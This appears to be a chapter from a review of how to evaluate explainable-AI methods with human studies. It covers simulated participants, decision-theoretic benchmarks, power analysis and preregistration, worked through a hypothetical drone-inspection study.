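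People seem to need information about a model's uncertainty. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* cites a 2025 study by Mark Steyvers and others, in which people who read language models' explanations overestimated how accurate the models were. It also cites earlier work by some of the same researchers, in which people made better decisions when shown a classifier's uncertainty than when shown only its prediction. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations tended to be more informative when the model stated higher confidence in its answer. If this finding holds, low stated confidence would be a reason to doubt the explanation as well as the answer.

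Other explanations describe what a model's training encouraged. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores responses, and its scores can favour behaviour that nobody intended. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) presents a method for describing in words what the scores favour. A language model compares responses from successive stages of training and proposes objectives, such as conciseness. The method keeps the objective that best explains the scores, then repeats the search on the part of the scores still unexplained.

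The resulting lists captured more than 90% of the reward models' behaviour. In one case, they showed that training was making a model more willing to discuss illegal acts. In studies with people, the objectives explained the trained model's behaviour significantly better than those found by rival methods. Descriptions like these are probably more useful to a developer or auditor than to an analyst, because they cover general tendencies rather than the reasons for a particular answer.

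### Can a language model replace the participants?

Because human studies are slow and expensive, some researchers have language models simulate the user as well. The simulated user has to do what a person would do, including making mistakes, which is different from grading an explanation's quality.

The best evidence for using GPT-4 in place of human judges comes from Chen and colleagues' 2023 experiment on related questions. In judging which answer an explanation implied, average agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.50 between two people and 0.49 between GPT-4 and a person. On a second task, choosing the better of two responses, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with one another (0.30 against 0.27).

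*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* found much worse agreement. Its language model matched the volunteers' yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time. Explanations barely helped people, but they raised the simulated users' accuracy by about 31 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. Some of that gain may have come from the models guessing more often once they had an explanation.

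Participants in the two experiments had different tasks, which may explain the conflicting results. Chen and colleagues had people apply a fixed rule about what follows from a text, and accepted only those who had passed a qualifying exam. These restrictions remove much of what makes people differ from language models. The volunteers in the other experiment had to guess what GPT-4 would answer, and could use hunches and shortcuts.

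Studies outside explainable AI also give reason for caution about using language models to simulate participants. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded questions in ways that greatly changed their meaning. The models' responses then differed notably from people's, even for a model that other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. Schröder and colleagues recommend checking simulated participants against real ones for every new use. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) compared GPT-4o with 30 people and found signs of bias and shallow judgement that kept it from simulating them accurately.

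*ConSim* (2025) proposes a more modest role for simulated users, in which they allow experiments at a much larger scale and help researchers decide which human studies are worth paying for. That seems reasonable for finding explanations that contain no useful information, since a capable model that can't predict anything from a text probably hasn't missed much. A good result is harder to interpret because a language model, like Rutgers' stand-in learner, may get more out of an explanation than a person would. Unlike a person, it also won't skim the text because it is tired or in a hurry.

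## How should a user study of explanations be designed?

Suppose a delivery company's drones learned to fly by reinforcement learning. After each flight, a diagnostic program checks the flight data and recommends either grounding the drone or clearing it for its next delivery. An operator makes the final decision. A new version of the program also explains each recommendation by marking part of the flight path and giving a reason, such as "drifted left in light wind". The company wants to know whether these explanations help operators catch faulty drones. This study and its numbers are imaginary, but researchers face the same choices in real studies.

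### Who are the users, and what do they need to know?

Asking a few operators what they need is a sensible first step, because they may not need an explanation of each recommendation. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems. Only about half said that they always wanted explanations or needed better ones, although the researchers had expected everyone to want better explanations than they were getting. Some didn't care how a system worked, while others wanted technical detail. Interviewees asked about the data more often than about the inner workings of the AI. Many also wanted to see cases near the limits of what the system could handle, to try different inputs, or to talk to the developers.

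The researchers turned the interviews into a "Stakeholder Playbook", which lists what people in different roles want explained, whom they need access to and what developers should be careful about. Job titles were a poor guide to these needs, partly because nearly all the interviewees had worked in more than one role.

Drone operators might get more from a short list of the program's typical mistakes, such as false alarms on gusty days, than from a reason for every recommendation. But a repair engineer needs to know which part has failed. If researchers tested engineers instead of operators, they might choose an explanation that operators would ignore. The interviews are limited evidence, since the interviewers recruited 18 people through their own contacts, and what people want isn't always what helps them. But the interviews are a good reason to consider several kinds of explanation before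 building one, and to record how often operators open an explanation when they don't have to.

### The task

Each participant judges 50 drones from recordings of their flights and the program's recommendations. Ten of the drones are faulty, and the program is right about 40 of the 50:

| | Program recommends grounding | Program recommends clearing |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty drones | 8 | 2 |
| Working drones | 8 | 32 |

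Participants get 1 penalty point for grounding a drone, whether or not it has a fault, because someone has to inspect it. They get 4 points for flying a faulty drone. They start with a cash bonus, and each point reduces it.

A pilot study without explanations can show whether the task is too easy or too hard for explanations to make a difference. Real drones would probably have fewer faults than those in the study, but at a realistic rate of one in 200, most participants would never see one. But people who see a fault every few minutes may be more watchful than they would be at work.

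### Can participants work out the best decision?

Suppose an operator clears a drone that a program recommended grounding, and the drone turns out to be faulty. Many researchers would call this under-reliance. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can blame a participant's judgement only if the participant had enough information to identify the best decision.

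In the drone study, the best decision depends on how common faults are. If a drone has a probability $p$ of being faulty, flying it costs $4p$ points on average and grounding it costs 1, so operators should ground it when $p$ is above 25%. If $b$ is the share of all drones that are faulty, then the probability for a drone that the program wants to ground is

$$p = \frac{0.8\,b}{0.8\,b + 0.2\,(1-b)}.$$

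With $b$ at 20%, $p$ is 50% and the operator should ground the drone. But an operator who isn't told how common faults are might assume from experience that $b$ is 5%. That would make $p$ about 17%, so the operator would clear the drone and get a bad score despite reasoning correctly.

The scoring rule also matters. If participants earned a fixed bonus for each correct decision, grounding and clearing a drone would be equally good when the chance of a fault is 50%. If they got a flat fee, they would have to guess how the researchers compare a crash with a wasted inspection. Judging decisions by their outcomes can also mislead. When the program recommends clearing a drone, the chance of a fault is only 2 in 34, so an operator who sees no other sign of a fault is right to clear it, even if the drone later fails.

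Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Their argument applied to 39 of these, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only seven of the 39 gave participants enough information in every condition, and another three did so in some conditions. In 25, researchers judged decisions by a different rule from the one that determined participants' pay. Many claims from that period that people irrationally over-rely or under-rely on AI therefore have less support than they seem to.

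As Hullman and colleagues accept, a randomised comparison can still show that explanations changed people's decisions and whether accuracy rose or fell, but it can't show that the people who decided badly were irrational.

Telling participants the fault rate seems right in a study meant to identify mistakes of reasoning, even though real operators have to estimate it for themselves. Hullman and colleagues argue that participants don't bring their real goals and beliefs into an experiment anyway, so leaving out information mostly makes them guess what the researchers have in mind. If the company wants to know what its operators do with their own beliefs about faults, it should study them at work and describe what they do without calling it biased.

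Researchers should tell participants the fault rate, how often the program is wrong in each direction, and the consequences of each kind of mistake. They can ask a few questions before the task to check that participants understood.

### Comparing operators with an ideal user

Once the problem is well defined, researchers can calculate how well an ideal user would do, meaning someone who extracts everything useful from the available information and always makes the best choice. Knowing only the fault rate, this user would clear every drone and lose 10 × 4 = 40 points. With the recommendations, the ideal user would follow all of them and lose 16 points for groundings and 8 for the two missed faults. To estimate the loss with the recordings as well, researchers could train a model to predict faults from the flight data and test it on new drones. Suppose the answer is 14 points:

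| Who decides | Points lost on 50 drones |
|---|---|
| Ideal user who knows only the fault rate | 40 |
| Ideal user who also has the recommendations | 24 |
| Ideal user who also has the recordings | 14 |
| Ideal user who also has the explanations | 14 |
| Real operators without explanations | 30 |
| Real operators with explanations | 27 |

The explanations don't help the ideal user. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that explanations never help such a user when a program computes them from its inputs and output and the user already sees both. An ideal user would have noticed the drift without the mark on the flight path. Real operators might miss it, so an explanation can help them use information they already have. If operators saw only the recommendations, the explanations could give even an ideal user new information.

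Here the explanations close 3 points of the 16-point gap between real operators and the ceiling. With or without explanations, operators also do worse than they would by following every recommendation. A paper that reported only a significant improvement would omit both facts.

Comparing people with the ceiling can also show in advance whether a study is worth running. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations added almost no information to people's own judgements, and they changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. In another experiment, people did badly at spotting fake hotel reviews alone and had much more to gain. Heat maps over the words raised their accuracy by 10 points. But heat maps that highlighted random words raised it by 7, so much of the gain may not have depended on which words were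 highlighted.

The same approach can guide the design of explanations. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) describes an explanation that shows how each feature of a case affects the value the AI adds to people's own judgement. People improved more when they saw this explanation alongside a standard feature attribution than when they saw the attribution alone.

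The ceiling is only an estimate. It may be too high if a model of complicated flight data memorises particular drones, so Guo and colleagues group similar cases and check the result on new ones. It can also be too low if operators know something that isn't in the data, such as that a rotor has a crack. Researchers can then treat the operators' own decisions as extra information for the ideal user. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines the ceiling more narrowly, letting the ideal user choose only between the person's answer and the AI's.

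### Conditions and measures

The researchers randomly assign participants to one of three groups. One group sees only recommendations, another also sees explanations, and the third sees recommendations with placebic text such as "the flight data indicate a fault". The company already uses the program, so the study doesn't need a group that works without it. Following every recommendation is a useful baseline that needs no participants. Having each person work both with and without explanations would require fewer people, but what they learned from the explanations could affect their later decisions when no explanations are shown.

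The main measure is points lost, which also determines pay. The researchers also count mistakes separately for right and wrong recommendations, and time each decision. Gyevnar and Towers warn that time is easy to measure but very noisy. The researchers still record it because the company might want an explanation that halved the time per drone, even if it didn't change the score. At the end, participants predict the program's recommendations for ten new drones and rate how well they understand the program. Stumpf and colleagues recommend measuring both, to see whether people's confidence in their understanding is justified.

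### How many participants?

The power of a study is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, and treat a difference as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. With two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2},$$

where $d$ is the true difference divided by the standard deviation of people's scores. Suppose this standard deviation is 9 points:

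| True benefit in points | $d$ | People needed per group | Power with 50 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 | 0.52 | 59 | 74% |
| 3.0 | 0.33 | 142 | 38% |
| 1.8 | 0.20 | 393 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 0.09 | 1,940 | 7% |

The top and bottom rows use Haag's average effects for explained advice, compared with no help (0.52) and with unexplained advice (0.09). With 50 people per group, a study would probably detect that explained advice is better than no help. It would have only a 7% chance of detecting the added effect of the explanation, barely above the 5% chance of a false positive if explanations had no effect.

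Small studies also exaggerate the effects they do find. With 50 people per group, a difference must be at least 0.39 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect is 0.09, every significant result will be at least four times the true size or in the wrong direction.

Most published studies are even smaller. *SPHERE* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate systems that people use together with AI, found that only 5 of 39 papers had more than 30 participants. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found an average of 34.5 participants per study. Twenty-one of the purely quantitative studies it covered had 16 or fewer, and only six of those listed the small sample as a limitation.

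*Explanation Navigator* describes a better-planned study. Its researchers calculated that they needed 53 people in each of six conditions and recruited 320 in total. They assumed a medium effect, which for two groups means about half a standard deviation. That may be reasonable for testing whether people understand an explanation, but it is more than five times Haag's average effect on decisions.

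The drone researchers should instead ask how large a benefit must be to be worth having. If the company wouldn't pay for an improvement of less than 3 points, the researchers need 142 people per group, or 426 in all. They would probably miss a benefit of 0.8 points, but the company wouldn't act on it.

Having each person judge more drones can also reduce the number of people needed. If half of the variation in scores comes from the limited number of drones each person sees, doubling that number to 100 would cut the people needed per group from 142 to 106. But people would get tired and may stop reading the explanations.

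### Preregistration and analysis

If researchers test ten unrelated measures and explanations affect none of them, the chance of at least one significant result is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. They could then claim that the measure with the significant result was their main one from the start. To prevent this, researchers can preregister the study by publishing a dated plan before they collect data. The plan should name the hypothesis (which DARPA's scoring system for study designs also graded), the main measure, the number of participants, the reasons for excluding anyone and the analysis. Researchers can still explore other patterns in the data if they say that they hadn't planned to.

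The main result is the difference in average points lost between the group with explanations and the group with only recommendations, with its 95% confidence interval. Suppose the group with explanations loses 0.5 fewer points on average. With 142 people per group, the interval for this benefit would run from −1.6 to 2.6, which makes a benefit of 3 points unlikely. With 25 per group, it would run from −4.5 to 5.5, so the explanations could be very useful or clearly harmful. Neither result is statistically significant, but only the larger study gives the company a reason not to buy.

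For individual decisions, a mixed-effects model accounts for differences in people's skill and in how hard each drone is to judge. *Explanation Navigator* also uses one. An analysis that ignores these differences might treat 50 decisions by one person as if they came from 50 different people.

### Designs that others can reuse

At the 2025 Dagstuhl seminar, Nava Tintarev pointed out that explainable AI has few replication studies. Stumpf and colleagues report three designs that groups at the seminar sketched for others to adapt:

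| | Tumour images | Hiring | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Improve the AI | Check that it is fair | Support a decision |
| Participants | Medical experts | Applicants, hiring managers, watchdogs, job-centre staff | Nurses |
| Task | Correct the AI's labels | Judge how well the AI does its job | Choose who gets a free bed |
| Main measures | Experts' accuracy, and the AI's after retraining | Perceived fairness, understanding, trust, fidelity | Choosing the right patient, appropriate reliance |
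| AI's mistakes | 3 in 20 | Not specified | 1 in 5 |

For an audit, the seminar considered fidelity and the auditor's actual understanding important, but not reliance or the joint performance of person and AI.

The intensive-care design is the closest to the drone study. Nurses first choose a patient alone, then see the AI's ranking with a counterfactual explanation, a feature attribution or no explanation. The researchers score each choice by the patient's position in the true ranking, and report results separately for right and wrong advice.

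The groups kept the AI's error rate low because they worried that frequent mistakes would destroy participants' trust. But with three mistakes in 20 images, each expert has only three chances to catch one, so the study would need many experts to measure well how often they do. The tumour group also left open whether to tell participants the AI's real accuracy or a fixed figure such as 95%. Hullman and colleagues' argument supports giving the real accuracy, because people who reason correctly from a false figure will make mistakes.

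None of these designs specifies a number of participants, although the hiring group recommends a power analysis. A team that adapted one would still have to decide how serious different mistakes are and choose most of the cases.

### How much rigour is enough?

A company that has to decide next month can't run a study with 426 people first. Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues argue in *Top Ten Recommendations for the Development and Assessment of AI Systems* (2022) that testing a prototype doesn't require the rigour of a laboratory experiment. They recommend small studies of specific hypotheses, with experienced operators among the participants and tasks that resemble the real work. If a sample of ten shows no clear gain, they write, "something is very wrong with the system design". They describe a senior official who said the military was losing enthusiasm for experiments that cost too much,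 took too long and produced data that were already obsolete.

Their example is a redesigned workstation for operators of a military radar aircraft. Eighteen operators had about five hours to learn and use the new interface, after hundreds of hours with the old one. They still performed notably better with it than past records showed for the old interface.

Ten people are enough to detect a very large benefit. If the drone researchers compared the average loss of ten operators with a well-established average of 30 points, they would have 80% power to detect a gain of about 9 points, which is more than half the distance to the ceiling. But an explanation that truly saved 3 points would appear useless or harmful in about 15% of such studies.

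Whether ten is enough depends on how large a benefit the company wants. Hoffman and colleagues set a high standard because operators do. One person they interviewed would reject a tool that didn't allow success on 85% of key tasks at the first attempt. A company with a similar standard can sensibly use a quick test to reject poor designs. But the test can't show that a small benefit is absent, and a comparison with past records can't rule out that operators improved because someone was watching.

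*Recommendations for the Development and Assessment of AI Systems* (Hoffman, 2022) lists signs of "over-design", including needlessly many participants, conditions, hypotheses and measures. The warning about conditions applies to large studies too, since each extra group in the drone study requires another 142 people. But 142 people per group is not excessive for detecting a benefit of 3 points.

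### Crowd workers or operators?

The company may not have 426 operators, but researchers can recruit that many people online in a few days. *Explanation Navigator* reports a pay rate of $24.40 an hour for its online participants. At that rate, paying 426 people for an hour would cost about $10,400 before fees.

Online participants may know little about the task. In that study, the AI judged applications for a credit limit, and 81% of participants reported less than moderate familiarity with applying for one. A person who has never flown a drone might learn from an explanation that drifting in light wind is a bad sign, while an operator already knows this and might gain nothing. But operators could also benefit more, if only they know enough to see that an explanation is wrong. The company therefore can't infer from crowd workers' results even whether its operators would benefit more or less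 than they did.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) finds that the vast majority of studies recruit non-experts. It recommends that researchers report participants' knowledge of the subject, of AI and of data analysis, preferably measured by a test rather than self-ratings, and that they repeat studies with other kinds of users.

A reasonable plan for the drone study has three stages. First, ten operators try the explanations so that the researchers can fix obvious problems. Then 426 crowd workers get some training, take a short test on drone faults, and do the main study. Finally, as many operators as possible do the same task. If the company has only 40 operators, their results will be too uncertain to confirm a benefit of 3 points, but they could show that operators use the explanations very differently from crowd workers.

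### One session or long use?

A single session is cheap, and all participants work with the same version of the program, but it mostly measures how people use the program when they first encounter it. Letting participants practice on a few drones first would help. Telling them the outcomes of their decisions might also help, although Berger and colleagues cite a review of 124 studies in which only six did this. Such feedback also changes the experiment, because participants learn the program's real error rates as they go, so the best decision for a given drone can change during the session.

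Over months, operators might stop reading the explanations because the program is usually right, or come to rely on the marks and search the rest of the flight less carefully. Researchers could test this by adding explanations at randomly chosen depots and recording groundings, missed faults and how often operators open an explanation. With only three depots in each group, the trial could detect only a very large effect on missed faults, because faults would be rare and operators at the same depot would influence one another. It could still show whether most operators had stopped opening the explanations by the second month.
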